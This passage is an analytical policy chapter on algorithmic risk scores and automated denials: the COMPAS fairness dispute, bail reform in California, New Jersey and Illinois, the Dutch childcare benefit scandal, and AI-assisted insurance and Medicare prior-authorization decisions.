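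The third flaw, the unobserved outcome, makes it hard to tell whether any of these tools is better than a judge. But the public argument began over how a tool's visible mistakes are distributed between Black and white defendants.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The news organization ProPublica used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published with a widely read 2016 article, describes how its reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a medium or high score as a prediction of it. For the 7,214 defendants with two full years of records, the results by race were as follows.

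| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica took the second and third rows as proof of bias. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score.

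Northpointe cited the last row of the table in its response. A medium or high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for either race, which the company considered the right test of fairness. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also defended the tool and blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica replied that the gap grew when it counted only high scores, with Black defendants three times as likely to get a false high rating.

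Chouldechova showed that the two sets of figures are tied together. The equation is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The false positive rate, FPR, is the share flagged by the tool among people whom police did not rearrest. The *base rate* $p$ is the share of the whole group whom police rearrested. The tool's precision, PPV, is the share of flagged people whom police rearrested, and its detection rate, $1-\text{FNR}$, is the share of rearrested people whom it had flagged.

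Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a detection rate of 0.6. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, police will rearrest 500, and the tool flags 300 of them. Since only 60% of the people it flags are rearrested, it must also flag 200 of the 500 who are not, a false positive rate of 0.40. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.3, the tool flags 180 of the 300 who are rearrested and 120 of the 700 who are not, a false positive rate of about 0.17. The tool has the same precision and detection rate in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

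With base rates of 51% and 39%, no tool could have satisfied both Northpointe and ProPublica. One way to suit ProPublica is to cut the false positive rate among Black defendants to the white rate. Chouldechova estimated that doing this while holding precision at the white level of 59% would make the tool miss about 70% of the Black defendants whom police went on to rearrest, up from 28%. Another option is to set a different cutoff for each race, but then the same rating would no longer mean the same risk for both.

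Both sides had calculated correctly, but they disagreed along the usual political lines about the standard for judging the tool's output. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation argued that a higher false positive rate for Black defendants proved that COMPAS worked as it should.

That defense assumes that the recorded base rates are accurate. Suppose half of each group commits a new crime, but police catch 90% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 45% and 30%, and an analyst who trusts them will mistake a difference in policing for a difference in behavior. Chouldechova warned that tests of fairness can mislead for this reason. The proxy problem therefore affects the test as well as the tool, and more data of the same kind would not resolve it.

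### What jailed defendants would have done

A tool's developers can observe outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. These defendants may differ from those who were jailed in ways that judges noticed but the records omit, such as how they behaved in the courtroom.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around part of this problem by using the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, the two sets of 100 defendants are alike. An analyst can take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are on record, and let an algorithm choose the 10 riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 people free in each set, so the analyst can compare how many got into trouble without guessing what anyone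 in jail would have done.

This method can show whom else the lenient judge should have jailed, but not what the 10 people whom even that judge jailed would have done if released. To estimate the effects of letting an algorithm make every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer outcomes for jailed defendants from those of similar people whom judges had released. In their simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in the main analysis meant missing court, because the cases came from New York City, where the law required judges to consider only that risk.

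The study also addressed a second objection, that judges may care about things the algorithm does not account for, such as violence or racial inequity. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible alongside smaller racial disparities. Both political sides could want these large benefits. But no algorithm can decide how to divide them between less crime and fewer people in jail, so a court has to choose.

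Real courts have only shown judges a score and let them decide, which is a much weaker change than the one simulated. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a team led by the statistician Kosuke Imai ran a trial in which a judge saw PSA scores in some first hearings, chosen at random, and not in others. The scores had little effect on the decisions overall. Later analysis of the trial found that they did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the tool mechanically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. A trial of a nine-factor tool in one county does not refute a simulation with a much richer model, but courts mostly use tools like the PSA. In Kentucky, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that a 2011 law requiring judges to consider a risk score changed their bail decisions at first, but that they then drifted back to old habits.

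### The case against the scores from each side

In 2018 a coalition of more than 100 civil rights and community groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the NAACP, opposed replacing money bail with risk scores. Their statement, The Leadership Conference's *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, called for ending money bail and releasing most accused people without any score. Because many courts already used scores, it also set terms for their use. It said that a tool must never recommend jail, only release or a hearing, and that the defense must be able to inspect and challenge the inputs. Courts should also withdraw any tool that does not measurably reduce the number of people in jail. The groups believed that deciding how much risk justifies jail is a political choice that no algorithm could make.

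The Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns* collects the signers' explanations, and several closely match the technical criticisms. Monique Dixon of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund said that biased policing makes Black and Brown people look riskier in the data. David Robinson of Upturn, a research group, wanted people to ask "risk of what?", because records of missed court dates and failed drug tests cannot show who will flee or hurt someone.

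The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund offered outcome data that is usually missing, because it had paid bail for more than 3,000 people, many of whom would otherwise have waited in jail. New York City's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients a moderate or high risk of flight and had not recommended them for release, but 95% of the fund's clients made every court date. This is good evidence that the tool overestimated those clients' risk of flight, but weaker evidence about everyone in jail, because the fund chose whom to help.

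The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted risk scores for years, stopped supporting them in February 2020. It had come to believe they could not be part of a racially fair system.

Sheriffs and some victims' families made the opposite complaint, that the scores let dangerous people out. In New Jersey, June Rodgers sued Governor Chris Christie and the foundation that had developed the PSA after her son Christian was shot dead in 2017. The man accused of killing him had been released days earlier, after an arrest on a gun charge. Federal courts dismissed the suit, finding that a risk score was not a product under the state's product liability law. One mistake cannot show that a tool is too lenient or too harsh, but the news covers killings by people who were released and not the jailing of harmless people.

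Bail companies had the most to lose, and they could borrow from both sets of critics. They did so in California.

### Senate Bill 10 and Proposition 25

Governor Jerry Brown signed California's Senate Bill 10 in August 2018, saying that rich and poor alike would now be "treated fairly." The law would have ended money bail statewide. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California's cash bail system, is rejected* (2020), jails would have released most people held for misdemeanors within 12 hours. People held on felony charges would have had a risk assessment. Those rated low or moderate risk could have gone free, perhaps under supervision, and those rated high risk would have stayed in jail until their first court hearing.

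The Public Policy Institute of California estimated from 2015 data that about 142,500 people arrested for misdemeanors each year, 39.6% of the total, would have been released sooner. Thousands of people facing more serious charges, who can now pay for release within a few hours, would have waited up to 36 hours for an assessment.

The law never took effect. Bail companies gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the law until November 2020. A yes vote on the referendum, Proposition 25, meant keeping the law. The industry spent more than $10 million on the campaign, or about 2% of the roughly $560 million it had collected in fees in 2018. Supporters of the law raised $13.4 million. Steve Ballmer, the former chief executive of Microsoft, and his wife Connie gave $6 million of it, and John Arnold, whose foundation had developed the PSA, gave $5 million.

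Supporters of the ballot measure included Governor Gavin Newsom, the state Democratic Party and a large service workers' union. VentureBeat listed Human Rights Watch, the ACLU's California branches, the NAACP and the state Republican Party as opponents. More than two dozen sheriffs also opposed it.

Human Rights Watch accepted that money bail was unjust but thought the new system would be worse. It called the law a backroom deal among legislators, judges and law enforcement unions. Judges could hold people before trial with no way to buy release, under criteria broad enough to cover nearly every felony case. County probation departments would get more money and power to run the scoring and supervise people. Defense lawyers worried about the score itself. The Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020) quotes Eric Schweitzer, president of their state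 association, describing a client "presumed to be unsafe because of a computer algorithm that can't be trusted".

Probation officials answered that scores could limit bias. According to one official's account, reported by KQED, police in Santa Barbara County were 2.6 times more likely to arrest young people of color than white young people, but the county's juvenile system, which used an assessment tool, released both groups at the same rate. Equal release rates are encouraging, but they can't show that the right people were released.

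The California Secretary of State's *Referendum on Law That Replaced Money Bail with System* contains the official ballot arguments, which combined complaints from left and right. Opponents warned of "computer-based profiling" that discriminates against minorities and poor neighborhoods. They also said that releasing people without bail during the pandemic had been disastrous because some had committed new crimes within hours. The president of the state NAACP, a victims' advocate and a retired judge signed the opponents' text. Alice Huffman of the NAACP wrote that computer models might be good for recommending songs and movies but had hurt communities of color when used to make decisions about jail or loans. On the same page, the sheriff of Riverside County said the law would make police work harder.

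About 56% of voters rejected the law. Lex Steppling, an activist who helped lead one of the opposition committees, said it would have "automate[d] racial profiling." Jeffrey Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, an industry group, saw the result as a historic moment for the right to bail.

### What the opponents shared

On the ballot, at least, the two sides named the same flaw. The civil rights groups sincerely believed that tainted police data made the risk scores racially biased. The bail industry's campaign repeated this argument, but the industry had an obvious interest in any argument that would keep money bail, which the NAACP and the ACLU also considered discriminatory. In Yandle's terms, the civil rights groups were the Baptists and the bail companies were the bootleggers. The civil rights groups were not fond of the bail companies, and Human Rights Watch said openly that it opposed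 the industry's efforts too.

Reason Foundation's *California Ballot Initiative Analysis* (2020) reports that opponents of the ballot measure noted that even groups hostile to cash bail, including the ACLU, had doubts about the algorithms. Reformers had no similar use for the sheriffs' stories of people arrested twice in a day, because those stories implied that courts should hold more people. Even if someone had shown that the tools were racially fair, Human Rights Watch would still have objected to the judges' new powers, and the bail companies would still have faced ruin.

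The bail industry wanted to keep cash bail, while Human Rights Watch wanted to abolish it, ban the scores, require release for most misdemeanors and lesser felonies, and give everyone else a full hearing. Under the law, judges and probation officers would hold power over release. Human Rights Watch distrusted that choice because judges might jail too many people, and the industry distrusted it because money would no longer matter.

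The opponents formed a blocking coalition, and a yes-or-no referendum suited them well. How many votes came from each side is unknown. The result looks like both ends of the political spectrum voting against the middle, but confusion may also have played a part. KTVU's *California retains cash bail, rejects punishment rollbacks* (2020) reports that Robert Hertzberg, the senator who wrote the law, blamed the measure's position at the end of the ballot, uncertainty over what a yes vote meant, and the pandemic's temporary zero-bail order. The same voters refused to restore harsher penalties for theft and other offenses, so the state had not simply turned tough on crime.

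The damage to legislation lasted longer than the alliance. Assemblyman Rob Bonta explained that lawmakers could not legally pass a substantially similar law after voters had rejected one, and he expected many to be afraid to try. *Bail Reform Is Not For The Light Hearted* (Pohl, 2020) found that the progressive opponents were surprised by the scale of their victory and unsure what would come next.

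### The courts fill the gap

In March 2021, the California Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot keep people in jail only because they are poor. The case concerned Kenneth Humphrey, who was accused of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne and had spent nearly a year in jail because he could not pay bail. Under the ruling, a judge must consider what a defendant can afford and whether something short of jail would be enough. The case was already pending before the vote, and SPUR (2020), a San Francisco policy group, had pointed out then that the court might limit money bail whatever voters did. The Bail Project's *The Kowalczyk Ruling Is a Warning to Courts* reports that counties applied the decision very unevenly.

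On April 30, 2026, the court went further in the case of Gerald Kowalczyk. According to The Marshall Project (2026), Kowalczyk had more than 60 earlier convictions and a long record of breaking release conditions, and he faced a nonviolent, small-dollar charge. The state's risk assessment put him in its highest category. A judge set bail at $75,000, which he could not pay, and then denied bail altogether. He spent six months in jail before pleading no contest to a misdemeanor.

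The California Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts may deny bail only in the categories of cases the state constitution lists. California Courts Newsroom's *Bail must be 'reasonably attainable' for nonviolent offenders, California Supreme Court rules* (2026) summarizes these as capital cases and serious charges where the defendant poses a threat of violence. In other cases, judges must generally set bail the defendant can afford.

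A high score therefore cannot make someone eligible for detention in California. It can still inform a judge's choice of release conditions, and many counties continue to use the tools. EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) noted that parts of the state were using them before the vote. California ended up with restricted cash bail, optional scores and stricter limits on judges. Nobody had campaigned for this combination, although it is closer to what Human Rights Watch wanted than to what the bail industry wanted.

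The public safety complaint persists. In August 2026 San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, told ABC7 San Francisco that the ruling would free more people charged with nonviolent crimes. She cited a man who was released after being accused of torturing a kitten and then missed a court date.

### New Jersey kept its score and Illinois did without one

New Jersey's law had a different political origin. Christie, a Republican, wanted judges to be able to hold dangerous defendants, which the state constitution then mostly prevented. The ACLU's state branch wanted poor defendants out of jail. The 2014 law addressed both aims, and voters approved the accompanying constitutional amendment that November. Since January 2017, the courts have used the PSA, judges have rarely set money bail, and prosecutors have been able to request detention at a hearing. Fox Business' *Judging by algorithm*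 reported that supporters said the tool limits prejudice, while critics feared that judging would become rote.

New Jersey's judiciary reported that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Part of the drop came before the new system started, so the score cannot have caused all of it. The share of defendants who appeared in court fell from 92.7% to 89.4%. Black people made up 54% of the jail population, the same share as in 2012. Conservatives could point to slightly worse attendance and civil rights groups to an unchanged disparity, but both partners had gained something they would lose if the system were repealed.

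Illinois abolished cash bail without relying on a score. Democrats passed the law in 2021, and prosecutors and sheriffs from dozens of counties sued to stop it. The state's supreme court upheld it in July 2023, and it took effect that September. Prosecutors can seek to hold someone only on a charge the law lists, and they must file a petition and prove at a hearing that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee. Judges may consult a validated risk tool, but they cannot deny release based on it alone. The defense is entitled to the scoring system and can contest it. These terms are close to the fallback demands in the 2018 civil rights statement.

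| State | Money bail | Role of a risk score | Route to jail before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, under the rejected 2018 law | Abolished | Required for most felony arrests | A judge's order, under broad criteria |
| California, since April 2026 | Allowed, but generally at an affordable amount | Optional | Categories in the state constitution |
| New Jersey, since 2017 | Allowed, but rare | Required | A prosecutor's request and a hearing |
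| Illinois, since 2023 | Abolished | Optional, and never sufficient to deny release | A prosecutor's petition, on listed charges, and a hearing |

New Jersey shows that a risk score can survive its critics when it is part of a deal that both sides value. In Illinois, Democrats had enough votes to write the rules for hearings that California's reformers had wanted, so they did not need a score or Republican support. The Illinois law is therefore more vulnerable if Republicans take power. Its first serious threat from outside the state came in 2025.

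On August 25, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "cashless bail." It directed the attorney general to list states and localities that had substantially eliminated cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and directed federal agencies to identify grants to those places that they could suspend or cancel. A separate order dealt with Washington, D.C. Because the order targets release without payment, a state is not exempt if its risk score is accurate, its formula is public or its error rates are racially balanced.

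## Benefit fraud and health coverage decisions, 2013 to 2026

A tax office that wrongly accuses a parent of cheating, or an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for nursing care, may never find out about its mistake, whereas a court usually finds out when someone it released commits a crime. Wrongful accusations and refusals become visible mainly when the person affected appeals, and few people do. In the Netherlands, politicians from the left and the center-right worked together to expose a case of this kind. In the United States, Republican and Democratic states have passed similar laws that keep a human in charge when a health insurer refuses care.

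### How the Dutch model chose suspects

The Dutch government pays parents an advance toward childcare, based on their own estimates of income and hours, and settles the account later, so honest parents can easily end a year owing money. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported on it in July 2020.

In 2013 the tax authority began scoring applications by the risk that they were inaccurate, using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why a score was high. Inaccuracy was also a poor proxy for fraud, since a parent could file an inaccurate application by misjudging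 next year's working hours.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants who did not have it received higher risk scores, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The tax authority used this input until 2018. Another input, the age of a person's citizen service number, was related to nationality because an adult with a new number has usually just moved to the country. Deleting the nationality field would therefore not have stopped nationality from affecting the scores. The data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was discriminatory, and unnecessary because less intrusive methods existed.

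No one could tell from the tax authority's records how many parents it had wrongly accused. Suppose the model flags 1,000 families and officials find fault with 600, although only 300 broke any rule. If 30 of the 300 wrongly accused families win an appeal, the records show 570 correct accusations. An auditor would calculate that the model was right 57% of the time, when the true figure was 30%. The 270 uncorrected mistakes would also go into the model's training data as examples of incorrect applications.

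Even parents who appealed often lost. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's position that parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. A parent could therefore lose an appeal over a small unpaid contribution, and the ruling would seem to confirm the original suspicion.

Families received bills for tens of thousands of euros. Heikkilä reports in Politico that a mother named Leysner spent nine years in a dispute with the authority and suffered depression and burnout. She received her first letter in 2012, before the model existed. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents because they had used the same childcare agency. The model was one part of a harsh system, and even a perfectly accurate score would not have made the repayment rule fairer.

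### The socialist and the Christian Democrat

Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt did more than any other members of the lower house to expose this. Leijten's Socialist Party was in opposition, but Omtzigt's Christian Democrats were in the government, so he was attacking ministers whom his own party supported.

Leijten objected that the state treated people with low incomes as suspects and that the benefit system made parents carry the financial risk of a childcare market. The Socialist Party wanted to replace the benefit with publicly funded childcare. Omtzigt was more concerned with the constitution. Officials had withheld documents, ministers had given parliament incomplete answers, and the courts had not protected citizens from the state. Omtzigt wanted stronger checks on government, including a constitutional court.

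Neither had to persuade the other, because their immediate demands were the same: release the files, stop collecting the debts and compensate the parents. They also relied on the same evidence, including parents' case files, reporting by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and a 2017 memo in which a lawyer inside the tax authority had warned that it was treating parents wrongly. Parliament did not see the memo until 2020. This was an incompletely theorized agreement in Sunstein's sense, and it was sturdy because evidence that discredited one partner's case would also have hurt the other's.

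The finding on nationality prompted politicians further to the right to raise concerns too. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), a record of written questions from parties in the lower house, members of Prime Minister Mark Rutte's center-right VVD wrote that the findings had shocked them and asked which other uses of nationality might be unlawful. In a reply also published by the Tweede Kamer, the government said it had corrected all three violations the data protection authority had identified.

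### After the government fell

A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and Rutte's government resigned on January 15, 2021. Rutte's party won the election two months later, and he stayed on as prime minister. The state offered each recognized victim at least €30,000. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality. The regulator wrote in its decision that its investigation had begun with a tip in April 2017.

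The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020, and parliament softened the repayment rule the same year. General rules for government algorithms came more slowly and were weaker. In 2022 the lower house passed a nonbinding motion calling for a human rights assessment before officials use an algorithm to make decisions about people. A public register of government algorithms opened that December, but in 2025 agencies were still not legally required to list their systems in it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties, including human oversight, on public bodies that use AI to decide who qualifies for benefits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

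Risk profiling continued elsewhere in the Dutch government. In 2024 ministers admitted that the student finance agency had indirectly discriminated when it chose which students to check for fraud, and set aside €61 million to repay them. In May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, warning of discrimination. By then Leijten and Omtzigt had both left parliament, in 2023 and 2025 respectively. Five years after their alliance won compensation and brought down a government, the country was still debating whether officials should profile people for fraud at all.

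### What an appeal can show

American health insurers face a similar accusation. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over, lets private companies run plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans often require *prior authorization*, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before treatment goes ahead. In November 2023 the families of two deceased members sued the largest of these insurers, UnitedHealth, over a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with earlier ones and estimates how long the patient will need care after leaving the hospital.

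The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarizes the central claim that UnitedHealth used the program to deny care in violation of its own insurance agreements. The families also allege that the company overrode patients' doctors and pressed employees to stay close to the predicted dates. If so, the tool would also have a proxy problem, because how long earlier patients stayed depended partly on what insurers would pay for.

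UnitedHealth denies this. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool only helps staff tell families and caregivers what support a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate." Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, notes that social media posts were still presenting this as breaking news almost three years later. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients appeal only about 0.2% of denials and that more than 90% of those appeals succeed. No court has ruled on either number, and even if both are correct, they are weak evidence of the error rate.

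Take 10,000 denials. Patients appeal 20 of them and win 18, so 90% of the appeals succeed. Nobody has checked the other 9,980. If all of those were correct, the insurer made 18 mistakes, an error rate of 0.18%. If all of them were wrong, it made 9,998 mistakes, a rate of 99.98%. In general, with $N$ denials, $a$ appeals and $r$ reversals, the true error rate $e$ satisfies

$$\frac{r}{N} \;\le\; e \;\le\; \frac{r + (N - a)}{N}.$$

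The gap between the lowest and highest possible error rates equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, and more appeals narrow it only slowly. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* cites an estimate by Archelle Georgiou, a former health care executive, based on limited data, that patients appealed 7% of denied claims and won two-thirds of those appeals. At those rates, the true error rate could be anywhere from 4.7% to 97.7%.

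All this assumes that every appeal is decided correctly. It is also hard to guess whether the appealed denials are more or less sound than the rest. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other denials may be sounder. But a frail patient who has just left the hospital may have an excellent case and lack the energy to appeal.

Checking a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them, avoids this problem. The inspector general of the federal health department did this in a 2022 report, cited in a letter from House members (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Reviewers examined 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If treated as a simple random sample, 250 cases give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The result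 covers many insurers and isn't specific to nH Predict, but it shows that reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen cases can narrow the wide range of possible error rates that remains when thousands of denials go unexamined.

A 2024 Senate investigation had better access to the insurers' records. Staff of the Democratic majority on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed to the increase, but the denial rates do not show how many of the new denials were wrong.

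The lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence. In February 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed, Law360 reported. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting all or part of six of the plaintiffs' seven requests, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on whether the case can cover all affected members to September. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

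### Why states of both parties chose human review

California and Illinois passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2024, and KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* lists at least four more states that did so in 2025: Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. Seven more followed in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Randi Seigel, a lawyer whose firm tracks these bills, told Axios in *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025) that "red states are mirroring provisions of laws introduced in blue states and vice versa."

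The laws differ in how much they let a machine contribute. The American Medical Association describes the Texas law, Holland & Knight (2026) describes the Utah and Washington laws, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* describes the Alabama law.

| State | Party that controls the legislature | Rule on denials | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | A licensed clinician must decide whether care is medically necessary | January 2025 |
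| Texas | Republican | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
| Washington | Democratic | An insurer may not rely solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care | June 2026 |
| Alabama | Republican | AI may not be the only basis for a decision, and insurers must disclose its use | October 2026 |
| Utah | Republican | A clinician must use independent judgment that AI does not dictate | January 2027 |

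An insurer can comply with a ban on relying "solely" on AI by having a doctor approve what the software recommends. The Texas wording is much stricter on paper, but insurers and regulators will have to settle when software has "partly" made a denial. The Texas insurance commissioner may also audit and inspect these tools, and could use that power to check a random sample of denials.

Both parties were largely responding to the same flaw and evidence. Patients could not learn why an insurer had refused them, and news reports suggested that no doctor had reviewed their cases. Alex Bores, a Democratic New York Assembly member, told KFF Health News that many people already find their insurers' answers "inscrutable" and that AI would add a layer that cannot explain itself. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed limiting AI in claims processing and giving regulators the right to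 inspect algorithms, and spoke of technology that reinforces "American values." In a December 2025 Fox News poll, nearly two-thirds of Democrats and just over three in five Republicans had concerns about AI.

Human review also suited both parties as a remedy because it does not set how much care insurers must pay for. A legislator who wants Medicare to spend less and one who wants it to cover more can both vote to have a doctor make the decision. Both parties were also content to give doctors this power. Their voters generally trust doctors, whereas in California's bail referendum the alternative to the score was a judge, whom one side thought too harsh and the other too lenient. However, the doctor who reviews a denial works for the insurer and is not the one treating the patient.

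Doctors had their own reasons to support these laws, since a denial can cost them income and an appeal takes up their time. In Yandle's terms, they were both Baptists and bootleggers. Insurers resisted the laws. Linda Ujifusa, a Democratic state senator in Rhode Island, described "tremendous opposition" to her bill, which passed only one chamber in 2025. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, says AI can speed up care and cut administrative costs, and wants a single national policy. But insurers had trouble arguing against human review because they said they already used it. Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial."

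The state laws don't cover the many employer plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills directly, because only the federal government can regulate those plans. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order threatening lawsuits and funding cuts against states with "excessive" AI regulation. His administration was then about to bring AI review into Medicare.

### Medicare pays companies to say no

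Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had rarely required prior authorization. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) introduced it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through a pilot called WISeR. The pilot covers a list of services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests, and CMS encouraged them to use AI.

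The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment on the service's average regional cost, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. If the average cost is $1,000 and the company's share comes to 10%, each refusal earns $100. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the program's records, found that poor quality scores reduce the payment by only 5% to 10%, so in this example an inaccurate or slow company would still earn at least $90 per refusal.

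CMS replies that the program does not change Medicare's coverage rules and has several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a reviewer. The company is paid only once per patient for each service, so it bears the cost of repeated reviews, and it loses that payment if a refusal is overturned on appeal.

The last safeguard depends on people appealing. At the rates alleged against UnitedHealth, a company would lose its payment on 18 of every 10,000 refusals. The figure for WISeR should be higher because resubmitting is easier than appealing, but the company still loses nothing when a patient gives up.

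The trial had a chaotic start. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, Newsweek) describes letters in which CMS reprimanded four of the six companies within three months. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for a first decision was three. The companies mostly blamed the rushed launch. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approval. Doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), while federal officials argued that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs.

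The first independent study compared the six states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months patients received 15% fewer of the back injections than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other listed services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the key question, whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, remains open. Appeals cannot settle it because they cover only denied requests, which leaves out both treatments that doctors decided not to request and wasteful treatments that were approved.

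### Whether the reviewer changes anything

Most of the state laws, and WISeR, rely on a clinician to catch a bad recommendation. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state laws he had seen require a human to sign off but don't specify how much review is enough. He expects reviewers to grow lazy and approve whatever the computer suggests. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, gradually went back to ignoring their risk scores, but they had no employer who profited from a particular decision.

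The most striking evidence of rubber-stamping comes from a 2023 ProPublica report that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a system that matched diagnoses to approved tests. Cigna says the process "is not powered by AI." A law that required only a clinician's signature would not have changed this process, because doctors were already signing the refusals.

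Figures from WISeR in Texas are more encouraging. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health, the company in charge there, approves about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. Of the 38 in every 100 requests that do not pass at first, 22 later pass, which is more than half. Some of these may have passed because doctors added paperwork, and the reviewers may not have been overruling the software at all. In Washington State, which has the same requirement for clinician review, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. The two states may have received different kinds of requests, but the contrast suggests that a company can meet the requirement and still be generous or strict.

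Nobody appears to have tested these reviewers with a randomized trial like the one in Dane County's bail court, although CMS could require its contractors to run one.

### Two unanimous votes and a party-line defeat

Opponents in Congress have tried to end WISeR rather than improve the review. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted unanimously to deny it funding, but Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* notes that the final spending law left the ban out. In June 2026 the committee voted unanimously for an amendment banning federal spending on WISeR or any other prior authorization model in traditional Medicare. Healthcare Dive reports that Lois Frankel, a Florida Democrat, worked on the amendment with Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican. Frankel complained that prior authorization by AI was displacing "the judgement of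 doctors."

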